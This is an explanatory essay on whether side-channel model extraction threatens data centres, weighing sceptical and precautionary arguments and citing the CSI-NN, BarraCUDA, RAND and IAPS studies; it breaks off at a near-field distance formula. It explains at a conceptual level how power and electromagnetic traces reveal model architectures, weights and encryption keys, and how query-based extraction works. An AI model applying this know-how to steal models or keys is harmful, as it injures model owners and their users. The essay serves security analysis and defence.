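# Whether side-channel model extraction is a practical threat to data centres

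## What the attack is and what the dispute is about

Side-channel model extraction is a way of copying a neural network, in whole or in part, without access to its files. A running computer draws varying amounts of current, emits weak radio waves, and takes longer over some operations than others. Engineers call such an effect a side channel when it reveals something about the program or its data. An attacker who records a side channel while a neural network runs can sometimes work out the network's design and, in a few experiments, the numbers it learned in training.

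The attack works in laboratories, but people dispute whether it matters in a data centre. Most of the successful experiments put a sensor at or near the chip, and data centres have guards, locked rooms and many machines running at once. Researchers who know the experiments well disagree. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, call the threat practical and argue that anyone physically close to the hardware, including the company that runs the cloud, could count as an attacker. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University who works on these attacks, wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can "scalably and predictably" recover the parameters of models with billions of them. The general press has been less careful. Popular Science titled its article *How hackers can break into AI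 servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*, but the experiment it covered, reported by Xiao, Feng and colleagues in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used five consumer graphics cards.

Data-centre operators have to decide whether to include side channels in their threat model, a statement of which attackers, with which access and resources, a system should withstand. Including them may require shielding, slower code or tighter control of visitors. An operator that leaves them out accepts that it might never notice such an attack, because a passive recording does not disturb the machine.

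### Why a chip leaks

A processor consists of transistors, tiny switches that change state when charge moves onto or off their gates. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun's *Differential Power Analysis*, the founding paper of the subject, starts from the fact that each change uses power and produces electromagnetic radiation. The number of switches that flip depends on what the chip is doing, so the total current varies with the computation.

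*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) studied microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and wearables. These chips reset the wires that carry data to all zeros before each instruction, so loading a number uses power roughly in proportion to the ones in its binary form. Loading 127 (01111111) therefore uses more power than loading 128 (10000000). The link between data and power is much harder to see in a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large neural networks, because it performs thousands of operations at once. But a GPU still emits steady radio signals from parts such as its voltage regulators and memory clock. Xiao and colleagues found that the strength of these signals follows the traffic to and from the card's memory, much as the strength of an AM radio wave follows the announcer's voice.

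A trace is a recording of such a signal during one run of a computation. Kocher and colleagues give the example of a one-millisecond operation sampled five million times a second, which yields a trace of 5,000 points. Batina and colleagues recorded about 4.6 million points for a small network that took just under ten milliseconds to run.

An attacker can learn some things by looking at a single trace. A network's multiplications look different from its activation functions, the formulas it applies to each neuron's sum, so the attacker can count the neurons by counting the alternations between the two. Activation functions also differ in duration. On one of the microcontrollers, ReLU, the most common, took about 6 microseconds on average, and softmax took about 814. The value of an individual weight affects the trace much less, so to find it the attacker collects hundreds or thousands of traces,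 sometimes millions, and compares them statistically to average out the noise. Horváth and colleagues point out that even counting layers from a trace often fails on bigger chips, because so much happens in parallel.

### What there is to steal

A network's architecture is the types, order and sizes of its layers. A thief who has it can sometimes add publicly available weights to get a tolerable substitute. The thief can also use it as a first step towards the real weights, since every published method that Horváth and colleagues list for recovering weights needs the architecture first. An attacker bent on sabotage can use the architecture to train a similar model and test attacks on it, such as small changes to a road sign that would make a car's vision system misread it. The architecture is worth more to a thief if it is unusual. Rakin observes that most practical applications use some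 version of a model from an existing pool, in which case the thief mostly learns which one.

Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run the model. The weights are the expensive part. Rakin gives a rough figure of more than $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief with the weights could use the model without paying for it, sell access to it, or study it for weaknesses at leisure. The thief may not need every digit, because a copy that gives the same answers on the inputs that matter is good enough for most purposes. This makes extraction somewhat easier than the number of weights suggests.

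Attackers can also target users' prompts and the model's outputs, in which case the victim is the customer. Medical images and private conversations pass through these chips, and an attacker may learn something about them without copying the model. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes a test on a commercial accelerator in which a classifier, trained only on electromagnetic traces, told handwritten digits apart with about 88% accuracy. Telling ten digits apart is much easier than recovering a page of text, but the attacker needed no knowledge of the network.

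Encryption keys are another target, and the oldest. A key is worth whatever it protects, so one that protects the stored weights or the connection that carries them may be worth as much as the model. Keys are also short and fixed in length, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out, while a network contains millions or billions of numbers. Weights are easier to recover in one respect, because they tolerate small errors, whereas a single wrong bit makes a key useless. In one test, Batina and colleagues recovered 0.890625 where the true weight was 0.89, and counted it a success.

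### Copying a model by asking it questions

Model extraction means recovering a model's architecture, its weights or a working copy without authorised access to its files. Side channels are one way to do this, but the better-known way is to send the model questions through its public interface and learn from the answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent less than $20 on queries to recover one complete layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, up to symmetries (transformations of the weights that leave the answers unchanged). The layer's dimensions also revealed the models' widths, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

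Distillation is a cruder method that trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, without trying to recover the original weights. Companies also commonly and legitimately use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using it against Claude through, by Anthropic's own count, about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

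The two routes need different defences. A company can limit queries, close suspicious accounts or make the model's answers less precise, but none of that stops someone who is measuring the machine. An attacker can also combine the routes. Training a substitute on a model's answers requires choosing an architecture, and a side channel can reveal which one the original uses.

### Degrees of access

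"Physical access" covers very different situations, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together. Five degrees are worth keeping apart.

- A probe on the chip. The attacker holds a small antenna within millimetres of the processor, sometimes after cutting open its package. This gives the cleanest signal.
- A sensor on a power cable. Maia, Xiao and colleagues measured the magnetic field around the cable that feeds a graphics card. The attacker has to open the computer's case but can leave the chip alone.
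- An antenna in the room or next door. Nobody touches the machine. Xiao and colleagues report reading architectures from as far as six metres.
- A program on the same machine. The attacker is a co-tenant, a customer whose software shares hardware with the victim's, and times how the shared parts respond. If a piece of shared memory answers quickly, the victim has probably just used it.
- No access. The attacker is not in the building and runs nothing on the machine, and sees only what an ordinary customer or someone watching the network could see.

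These are hard to rank by difficulty. Renting part of a cloud machine may be far easier than getting an antenna into the next room, if the cloud provider lets strangers share hardware at all. Rakin, like Mohammadi and colleagues, associates physical measurement mainly with edge devices (cameras, cars and other equipment outside the data centre, which an attacker can pick up or walk up to) and shared-hardware attacks with the cloud. This division reflects where researchers have found the attacks easiest. It suggests that physical attacks would mostly not be a problem for data centres, but a determined thief may accept considerable difficulty to get a model that cost $100 million.

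### From smart cards to neural networks

Governments worried about stray emissions long before anyone thought of stealing a neural network, and the classified American programme on them was called TEMPEST. Open research on power consumption grew quickly after 9 June 1998, when Kocher (1998) announced three related attacks from his company, Cryptography Research, in *Differential Power Analysis*, a message to the cypherpunks mailing list. Kocher and colleagues presented the full paper at the CRYPTO conference in 1999.

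Their main example was a smart card, a plastic card with a chip that holds a secret key, running the DES cipher. Trying every possible 56-bit key would take about 72 quadrillion attempts. Differential power analysis instead breaks the key into six-bit pieces, each with only 64 possible values. For each guess at a piece, the attacker calculates one bit that the card would have handled in each recorded encryption if the guess were right. The attacker then sorts the traces into two groups by the value of that bit and subtracts one group's average from the other's. If the guess is right, the difference has a spike at the moment when the card handled the bit. A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the difference shrinks towards zero as traces accumulate. Testing 64 guesses for each of eight pieces takes 512 tests, and the last eight bits can be found quickly by trial. In the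 paper's illustration, 1,000 traces were enough to show the spike clearly.

Kocher and colleagues reported that they took keys from almost 50 products this way. This is one reason security engineers hesitate to dismiss side channels as laboratory curiosities. But an attacker can physically hold a smart card for as long as they like.

Attacks on neural networks followed two decades later. Researchers had already inferred a network's structure from its memory traffic when Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, asked whether side channels alone could reveal a whole network. The finished paper of 2019, usually known as CSI-NN, showed that they could on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit chip and a 32-bit ARM design. The team opened the chip package, held a probe over the processor, fed the network known random inputs, and recorded the emissions. They identified the activation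 functions from their timing and found the weights one at a time with correlation power analysis, a relative of the smart-card method. Their largest fully connected network had four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, which works out at roughly 280,000 weights. The original classified handwritten digits with 98.16% accuracy and the copy with 98.15%. For a small image-recognition network of a different type, the figures were 78.47% and 78.11%.

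As a proof of principle this is hard to fault, but the conditions were generous. The attackers could feed in whatever they wanted, signals marked the start and stop of each computation so that the recordings lined up, and the software had no protection. Batina and colleagues argued that the effort grows only in proportion to the size of the network, that the method would carry over to GPUs, and that better antennas would make it unnecessary to open the package. The last two they did not test. In a later summary, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, in *SCA Strikes Back*, describe their target as an edge device, and so it was. The distance from there to a rack of GPUs serving a large language model is what the two sides have been arguing over since, and they part on five questions:

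1. How close does the attacker have to be? If the answer is millimetres, only people who can lay hands on a server matter. If it is metres, and through a wall, so does whoever rents the office next door.
2. What can the attacker take? Architecture, weights, prompts and keys differ enormously in size and value, and success with one does not imply success with another.
3. Who can get that close? Outsiders face fences and guards, but technicians, suppliers and the operator's own staff pass them every day.
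4. Are there easier routes? Someone who can fit a sensor inside a server might do better to tamper with it or copy its files, and someone who cannot get in can still query the model.
5. What does defence cost? Kocher and colleagues warned in 1999 that aggressive shielding can make attacks infeasible but adds significantly to a device's cost and size, and Batina and colleagues expected their own countermeasures to slow the computation down. A cheap precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely attack. An expensive one needs better evidence.

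## The case for leaving it out of data-centre threat models

Sceptics need only show that a data-centre operator has better uses for its security budget, even if the attack is possible. Most of their evidence comes from researchers who build these attacks but do not conclude that operators should ignore them. The strongest version of the sceptics' argument has five premises.

1. The attack needs access that guards deny. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, note that earlier attacks on weights generally assume unrestricted physical access, which is realistic for a camera or a drone. After Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) showed in *BarraCUDA* that two of Nvidia's small GPU boards leak weights, Nvidia advised users to prevent physical access.
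2. No side channel recovers weights at the scale of large models. This is Rakin's claim, and most of the case depends on it.
3. A data hall is noisier than a laboratory. Xiao and colleagues do not say this outright, but some of their results point that way. A busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer cut their accuracy at identifying layers from 97.1% to 88.4%, although at two metres it made almost no difference. They also left to future work the case of a model split across several GPUs, which is how companies often run large language models.
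4. Anyone who gets inside has easier options. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in GPU memory, describes an attacker who fits a device to the connection between a server's main processor and its GPU and reads the traffic. This yields the raw bytes of the model, so the thief has no need to infer weights from a faint signal.
5. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of this kind. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their attack with imagined thieves, such as an intruder posing as maintenance staff and a disloyal employee at a car company.

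### Rakin's argument

In a post on Computer Architecture Today, Rakin writes that an exact copy of a large network is "practically impossible" to get with existing side channels, even for a thief who has the victim's training data. He therefore sets a lower target, functional equivalence, which means that the copy matches the original on the inputs the thief cares about.

He thinks attackers have done well at recovering architectures. They have run programs on hardware shared with a victim and inferred the architecture from the timing of caches (small, fast stores of recently used data), patterns of memory access, and the moments when a GPU switches between customers' work. Physical attacks have also recovered the weights of simple networks on edge devices. But for models with billions of weights, he knows of no side channel that works "scalably and predictably".

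That claim covers only existing methods and leaves room for partial or lucky successes. Rakin goes further on attacks from programs on shared hardware, calling direct recovery of a modern model's weights an ambitious "and even impossible" goal. He also suspects that complete recovery by any side channel may be too ambitious even for a smaller vision model. The post contains no calculation or experiment to support these statements. They deserve some credence as the judgement of a specialist who has published on recovering weights, but they do not establish a limit.

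Rakin advises fellow researchers to go after coarser information. An attacker might learn how many of the weights are zero, how many bits the chip uses to store each weight, or the sign of each weight. He expects some of this to leak more easily as engineers optimise their models, because the shortcuts a chip uses for zeros or shorter numbers may be detectable. The attacker would then train a copy, using this information as a guide.

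This weakens the sceptical conclusion a good deal. If a thief can build a working copy without the exact weights, the difficulty of extracting them does not make the model safe. The thief would still need something to train the copy on. Rakin doubts that an attacker would usually have even part of the victim's training data, since customers keep it private. A thief could perhaps train on the model's own answers instead, as in distillation, but would again need accounts and queries that a company can monitor. Rakin presents the usefulness of coarse information mostly as something for researchers to study, and does not report an attack that has copied a large model this way.

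### Why a model is harder to read than a key

The best evidence for Rakin's claim comes from Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom (Horvath, Batina and Yarom) had also worked on BarraCUDA. They simulated a best-case attacker, who knows the architecture and sees exactly how many bits flip each time the chip adds the product of a weight and an input to a running sum. The attacker uses correlation power analysis, which predicts the bit flips for each candidate value of a weight and keeps the value whose predictions best match the traces.

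Fewer than ten noise-free traces were enough to recover a whole key for AES, a standard cipher. An attack on an image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights still got some of the weights wrong with 150,000 traces.

Qaiss and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The first is that a cipher scrambles its data, so varied inputs stay varied throughout, whereas a classifier reduces thousands of different pictures to a handful of labels. The values inside the classifier become more alike from layer to layer, which leaves the attacker less variety with which to tell one possible weight from another. The second reason is rounding. These networks store numbers in 16 bits, so the chip rounds off the last digits when it adds a small product to a large running sum. Two neighbouring values for a weight can then produce the same sum and therefore the same predicted signal.

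A thief who only wants a working copy needs far fewer traces, but the number still climbs quickly:

| Network | Layers | Noise-free traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | more than 200,000 |

The attempt on ResNet-18 failed even with 200,000 traces, and cost over $5,000 in computing. Qaiss and colleagues infer that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth, and they consider their techniques "unlikely to scale" to a model like GPT-3, which has 96 layers. Three networks are limited evidence for exponential growth, although the figures for successive layers within VGG-11 follow a similar pattern.

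These results came from a simulation without noise. To choose a realistic noise level, the team adjusted the simulation until it matched BarraCUDA's success rate of about 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second. But BarraCUDA had attacked a network with random weights, and had worked out each weight using the true values of the earlier ones. When the simulated attacker targeted a trained network and had to rely on its own earlier guesses, it recovered exactly only 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's from 12.24 million traces.

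These figures come from a simulation of image classifiers with the noise of a single laboratory set-up, so they don't show what a better-equipped attacker could do to a language model. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that better sensors and more traces would be enough for full recovery, which they expect to require new techniques.

They also found some support for Rakin's qualification. An attacker can usually tell which layer the extraction starts to fail at, because the best guess for each weight no longer stands out from the other guesses. The attacker can then keep the earlier layers and retrain the others. In their tests, this substantially reduced the training data needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's accuracy. An extraction that fails partway may therefore still save the attacker a lot of work.

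### What attack researchers claim for themselves

Much of the research is about devices that an attacker can take home. *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) describes model extraction as a major threat to neural networks built into products. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) extends this concern to language models, and considers an attacker near a device that is not connected to any network.

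Possessing the device makes extraction much easier. In BarraCUDA, the attacker opens the victim's device, places probes wherever the signal is best, and practises on a second device with identical hardware. For one of the two boards, the attacker must also be able to choose the network's inputs. Collecting the traces from the other board took ten days, and aligning them took another day or two. Each weight then took about six minutes of computing. At that rate, extracting a billion weights one after another would take more than 11,000 years. The work divides easily among many computers, so the main obstacle is the high cost of computing rather than the time.

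In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a network on one board and 316 from a single layer on the other. They lacked the computing resources to extract a full model, but believe a well-funded company or state would have them. They expect the method to extend to data-centre GPUs at greater expense, since a bigger chip has more processing units and the attacker may need several probes to cover them. In the later *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues detected traces of weights from a metre away, but they describe exploiting that signal as not yet practical.

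Xiao and colleagues recover only the architecture. Their method works poorly on kinds of layer that were missing from its training examples, and so on the unusual designs a thief would most want. When they trained it on one generation of graphics card and tested it on another, its accuracy at identifying layers fell to about 70% on average.

The research's focus on edge devices is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems, because it shows that researchers have mostly not tried the attack under data-centre conditions, not that they tried and failed. The focus is also not universal. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports an experiment on a microcontroller, but its list of possible attackers includes insiders at companies that host neural networks.

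### The budgeting argument

Even if all five premises are roughly right, the conclusion still depends on a claim about priorities, that money spent on side channels is taken from defences against disloyal staff, stolen passwords and software flaws. An engineer with the right password can copy the weights exactly, without a probe or statistical analysis. If an operator has not yet dealt with that risk, shielding its server racks seems a poor first step.

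In a made-up example, losing a model would cost its owner $100 million, and the yearly chance of losing it is 2% through stolen passwords and 0.01% through a side channel. A measure that halves the password risk saves an expected $1 million a year, while one that removes the side-channel risk saves $10,000. The operator should buy the first unless the second is about a hundred times cheaper.

But nobody has a good estimate of the 0.01% figure. If it were really 1%, the two measures would be worth the same. The absence of reported thefts does not help much, since a thief who only listens leaves no trace to report. The comparison also changes as an operator gets better at protecting passwords and software, because each further improvement is likely to reduce the risk by less, and a determined thief has more reason to try something else.

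Experiments can test several of the premises by measuring how close a sensor must be, how much noise a data hall adds, and how many weights an attacker can recover from a large model. Whether guards keep people away from the servers is also a question of fact, though the answer will vary from site to site. The premise about easier options is partly a judgement. Other routes exist, but whether a thief would prefer them depends on the thief's skills and fear of being caught. Copying files, for example, may leave a record where passive listening does not. How much unexplained risk to accept is also a judgement, so two operators could agree on every measurement and still decide differently.

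A data centre that leaves side channels out of its threat model can still have some defence against them. Checking who enters the building, escorting visitors and inspecting servers for added hardware make sense against ordinary insiders, and they also hinder someone with a probe. These measures do much less against an antenna on the other side of a wall, so the argument for spending nothing extra is strongest if the attacker has to reach the machine.

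## The case for including it

People who want data centres to plan for side channels mostly accept that the attacker has to get near the hardware, but they argue that some attackers have the money to do so. A foreign intelligence service could recruit a technician, rent the office next door or tamper with a delivery, and it may think a leading AI model is worth the trouble. The argument therefore applies mainly to companies with the world's most capable models, since those with ordinary models have little reason to worry about side channels.

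Rough figures suggest that stealing a model's weights could be worth the expense for an intelligence agency. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the budget of a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency at up to $10 million. If the agency would otherwise have spent $78 million on training, a $10 million theft breaks even at a success rate of about 13%. The agency may also value the weights at more than their training cost, because it could run the model privately, without the owner's monitoring, and train away the model's safeguards.

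### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. It listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a model's weights, in nine categories that run from software flaws to bribery. The team included a method if it found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented on the method thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

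RAND then defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, which a system reaches when it can probably stop attackers of that class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Some physical protections it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary security of a cloud provider's data centre |
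| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guards, and a log of visitors |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Routine searches for unauthorised devices |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks, and a ban on devices near the weights |
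| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Added noise and time delays to hide side channels, and supervision of everyone who enters |

Insiders don't fit neatly into this scheme because they have much less money and expertise than a criminal gang but already have access to sensitive systems. RAND groups the two because stopping them takes a similar investment.

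The same state can run operations of different classes. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth. A state would therefore have to choose an AI model over other targets for one of its largest operations. It would also need a strategic reason, because spending a billion dollars to save $200 million in training costs makes no sense.

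An attack can cost a state less than its budget suggests. RAND points out that a state with an established espionage service has already paid for much of the equipment, training and research, and can reuse them. One more operation may therefore cost far less than building the capability from nothing.

### Where RAND puts side channels

RAND lists side channels in the same category as wiretaps and attacks on computers with no outside network connection. Physical access is a separate category of seven methods, including walking up to a server, armed break-in and breaking into protected hardware. The last of these covers electromagnetic probing and power measurement, so an attack with a probe on the chip could fit either category. RAND thinks probably only large organisations that carry out many physical attacks develop the skills for it.

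RAND's security levels are the best indication of who it thinks could use a side channel. Its experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then placed defences against an attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. By that rule, leading intelligence agencies could carry out simple TEMPEST attacks in standard operations, while more advanced side-channel attacks would require top-priority operations by the most capable states. This inference is not certain, because RAND also adjusted the levels after further discussion with the experts.

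The placement is a little surprising, since the equipment can be cheap. RAND cites an experiment that used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room. A criminal gang with $1 million could afford that, and so could some insiders. The gang usually lacks a way to get close and people who can interpret the signal. An insider already has access, so one who also had the expertise, or who worked for someone with it, would be more dangerous than the levels suggest.

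RAND also defines success more broadly than Rakin does. It counts an attack as successful if the attack directly helps the thief towards the weights, even if the thief needs other methods to finish. Rakin's doubts are about recovering the weights themselves. RAND does not really contradict him, and reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, because there are too many numbers and the channel is too slow. RAND is concerned that an attacker could take a key that decrypts the weights or a credential that gives access to them.

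The experts disagreed about side channels more than about most attacks, and they also disagreed about levels 4 and 5 as a whole. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, special protection against side channels is a waste of money, because it is either unnecessary or unable to stop the attackers it is meant for.

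A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found a similar division among 20 experts consulted about protecting the techniques behind AI models. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that side-channel protection and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the cost. Most of those with a background in intelligence considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of operations that others do not, or they may be used to agencies that accept very high costs for security, and an outsider cannot tell which.

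### Nevo on what physical effects reveal

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, explained side channels in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He started from the point that a physical machine always carries out computation, although people think of it as abstract.

Nevo's main example is RSA, a widely used form of encryption that raises one number to the power of another. Computers commonly do this by going through the binary digits of the secret exponent. At each digit after the first, the computer squares its running result, and if the digit is 1, it also multiplies the result by the original number. For the exponent 13, or 1101 in binary, the steps are square, multiply, square, square, multiply. Squaring and multiplying use different amounts of electrical power, so someone measuring the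 power use can read off the digits. Nevo says this can break the encryption within minutes.

In a neural network, by contrast, the sequence of operations depends mainly on the architecture, and an ordinary layer performs the same multiplications whatever the weights are. The RSA example therefore helps explain why architectures leak fairly easily, but it gives less reason to expect weights to leak as easily.

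Nevo's more recent example also concerns a small secret. Researchers showed that malicious software on a phone could use the phone's microphone to work out a password that someone was typing on a nearby computer, because each key sounds slightly different. The phone's owner need not be the attacker or know about the recording. Such an attack matters to a data centre even if its GPUs are well shielded, because an administrator's password may open the same files.

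He is also concerned about co-tenants in the cloud, who can observe how much processing the others are doing.

### The call to harden AI chips

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wants governments to act before any theft is known to have happened. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, lists side channels among the attack techniques that defenders have neglected. It describes today's AI hardware as "likely poorly defended" against them. Independent researchers struggle to check how well the hardware is defended because chip makers keep their designs secret.

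IAPS recommends that governments fund research on hardening AI chips against side channels, along with work on supply chains and on stopping thieves from copying weights out of a building. For the United States, it suggests new programmes at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. It argues that companies will not fund enough of this work themselves, because a theft also harms national security and other firms. Responsibility for the hardware is also spread across many suppliers, so each may expect another to deal with the problem.

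This partly answers the budgeting argument. In the earlier made-up example, removing the side-channel risk saved the model's owner an expected $10,000 a year. If the theft would cost society $10 billion, a hundred times the owner's loss, removing the same risk is worth $1 million a year to society. A government could reasonably pay for a defence that the owner would reject.

But the larger loss also raises the value of every other defence. Halving the 2% risk from stolen passwords would now be worth $100 million a year. The argument supports more spending on security in general, but it doesn't make side channels a higher priority. For that, IAPS would need to show that research on chips costs unusually little for the protection it provides, or that companies have already dealt with the larger risks. Funding research is still easier to justify than shielding buildings, because research could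 also show that the risk is small.

The agreement between these three sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because their authorship overlaps. Nevo also co-wrote RAND's 2026 study, and that study's first author, Asher Brass-Gershovich, co-wrote the IAPS report. The three sources did, however, draw on dozens of experts between them.

### Buildings that outlast the attacks

A data centre may stand for decades, while side-channel attacks on neural networks have moved from microcontrollers to GPUs within a few years. An operator who plans only for today's attacks may end up with a building that doesn't protect against later ones. IAPS argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some are impossible to add afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put shielding against radio emissions at level 4, and advise companies that expect to need this level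 to start early on shielding and changes to their buildings.

Suppose shielding would add $10 million to the cost of a new building, or $50 million if added later. Leaving aside interest and any thefts in the meantime, including it at the start is cheaper on average only if the chance of needing it is above 20%. A cheaper compromise may be to leave room for shielding, or to put the most sensitive machines away from outside walls.

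The argument is weaker for the equipment inside the building. Operators replace accelerators much more often than buildings, and a new generation of chips may leak less, or leak differently enough that an old attack no longer works. Xiao and colleagues found that their method lost much of its accuracy when they moved from one generation of graphics card to another. Operators can also change the software that runs on the chips. Only decisions about walls, distances and room layout need to anticipate attacks decades ahead.

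It is also not certain that attackers will gain on their targets. Better sensors help attackers, but larger models leave more to recover, and simulations by Qaiss and colleagues suggest that depth makes the task much harder. The equipment that RAND cites as evidence of falling costs was for stealing keys. Keys have not grown as models have, so cheaper equipment is a stronger reason to protect keys than to expect the theft of whole models.

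Stolen weights lose some of their value as they age, but an operator cannot assume that a theft stops mattering when the next model comes out. Nevo told his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that a stolen model might still give a thief years of advantage, and that a model capable of serious harm remains capable of it after a better one appears. A thief interested only in commercial competition would have less to gain from an old model.

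### The absence of known cases

Advocates argue that thefts may have happened without being reported. A passive sensor doesn't log in, copy a file or slow the computer down, so the owner's usual monitoring wouldn't record it. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted also said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The lack of reported thefts is strong evidence that none have happened only if such thefts usually become public. Suppose an operator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen a model through a side channel. If 90% of such thefts become public, the lack of reports should reduce that estimate to about 1%. If only 5% do, it should reduce the estimate to about 9.5%.

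The advocates are right that the lack of known cases is only weak evidence against thefts having happened, but it isn't evidence that they have. The 10% in the example was an assumption, and the lack of known cases doesn't support it. The same argument applies to any attack that leaves no trace, including some that don't work. The case has to rest on other grounds, such as experiments and the past behaviour of intelligence agencies.

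States have been willing to put effort into side-channel attacks. RAND describes an operation in which the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. It also quotes a 1988 US Navy manual, which warned that foreign governments continually tried to exploit such emissions. Neither example involves the theft of an AI model, which is a much larger secret than a cipher machine's.

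The attack may also be easier to detect than the argument assumes. Someone has to place the sensor, power it, and collect or transmit the recordings. Staff might find a sensor inside a server during maintenance or in the searches that RAND recommends from level 3. A recording as long as BarraCUDA's ten days would also give the defender time to find the device. The argument is much stronger for an antenna outside the operator's premises, where its staff would have no reason to look.

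### What a partial leak is worth

An attacker can gain something without extracting a whole model. The most valuable small secret is probably a key that decrypts the weights. A terabyte of weights contains about 31 billion times as many bits as a 256-bit key, so the slowness of a side channel hardly matters if it leaks the key.

A thief who stole the key would still need the encrypted files, and IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because files of that size are hard to move out of a data centre unnoticed. This is a serious weakness in a plan that relies on the side channel alone, but a state could also bribe an employee or break into the network to get the files. An operator that encrypts its weights and assumes the files are then safe to copy would be especially exposed.

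Architectures and training techniques are smaller targets too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a side channel is more likely to yield a compact technique than a full set of weights, and that a good technique can improve many later models. A stolen technique is only valuable to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to use it. A side channel can also miss what matters most. It might reveal the sizes of a model's layers, but a new way of choosing training data would leave little sign in the finished model's power use.

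Small secrets are also easy to steal in other ways. RAND notes that an engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it. The experts in the 2026 study were most concerned about leaks through recruited insiders, careless conversation and former employees. Many thieves would find it easier to talk to someone at a conference than to use a sensor, though an outsider who can't recruit anyone may still want one.

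Partial recovery of the weights is harder to assess. Qaiss and colleagues found that it saved training data for image classifiers, but they did not test it on large language models. If the saving also held for those models, operators would have to worry about attacks that recover much less than a full copy. For now, the argument that partial leaks matter is much stronger for keys than for weights.

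### Which data centres need protection

Advocates differ on how widely these protections should apply. IAPS wants a security standard for AI data centres in general. It would start with current good practice and later become strong enough to withstand attacks by states. Governments could then require it when they buy computing services or approve chip exports. RAND ties the level of protection to the risk from each model. It sees no value in guarding copies of a model whose weights are already public, so its approach would exclude a data centre that runs only such models. It also presents its levels as a guide for security teams, not as rules.

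Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that one company might protect its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2. Other advocates want the strongest protection to be available but not compulsory. Thiergart (2025) gave the talk *Security* on behalf of a group that wants American laboratories to have the option of level 5. The talk included an informal estimate that most leading laboratories were then between levels 2 and 3. On that estimate, most had not reached the level at which RAND introduces protection against TEMPEST.

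RAND generally advises companies to have mature protections at one security level before they invest in the next, which is close to what the sceptics recommend. It makes an exception for companies that must reach a high level within a few years, because they may need to start the slowest work early. An operator that still gives hundreds of employees direct access to its weights should probably fix that first, but one designing a building to house the model a state most wants to steal has to consider shielding before the foundations are laid.

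The answer may also differ between chips and buildings. A chip maker can spread the cost of a better design over every chip it sells, and the design protects even customers who would never have paid for it themselves. Shielding protects only one site, so an operator has to pay for it again at each new site. It would be reasonable to support research on hardening chips for the whole industry while reserving shielded rooms for a few data centres. But if hardening made the chips noticeably slower, every customer would lose performance for protection that perhaps only a few need.

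## How far from the chip a sensor can work

The case for shielding a building depends on how far the signals carry. Researchers have recovered model architectures from a few millimetres to six metres away, but they targeted single graphics cards, and a data hall may contain thousands of accelerators.

### Near field and far field

A changing current creates electric and magnetic fields around it. Close to the source, in the near field, most of the energy stays around the source. If the source is small, the strength of these fields falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor at twice the distance receives an eighth of the signal. Further out, in the far field, the energy travels away as a radio wave, and doubling the distance only halves the signal.

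In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues give the usual formula for the distance R at which the far field begins:

R = 2D²/λ

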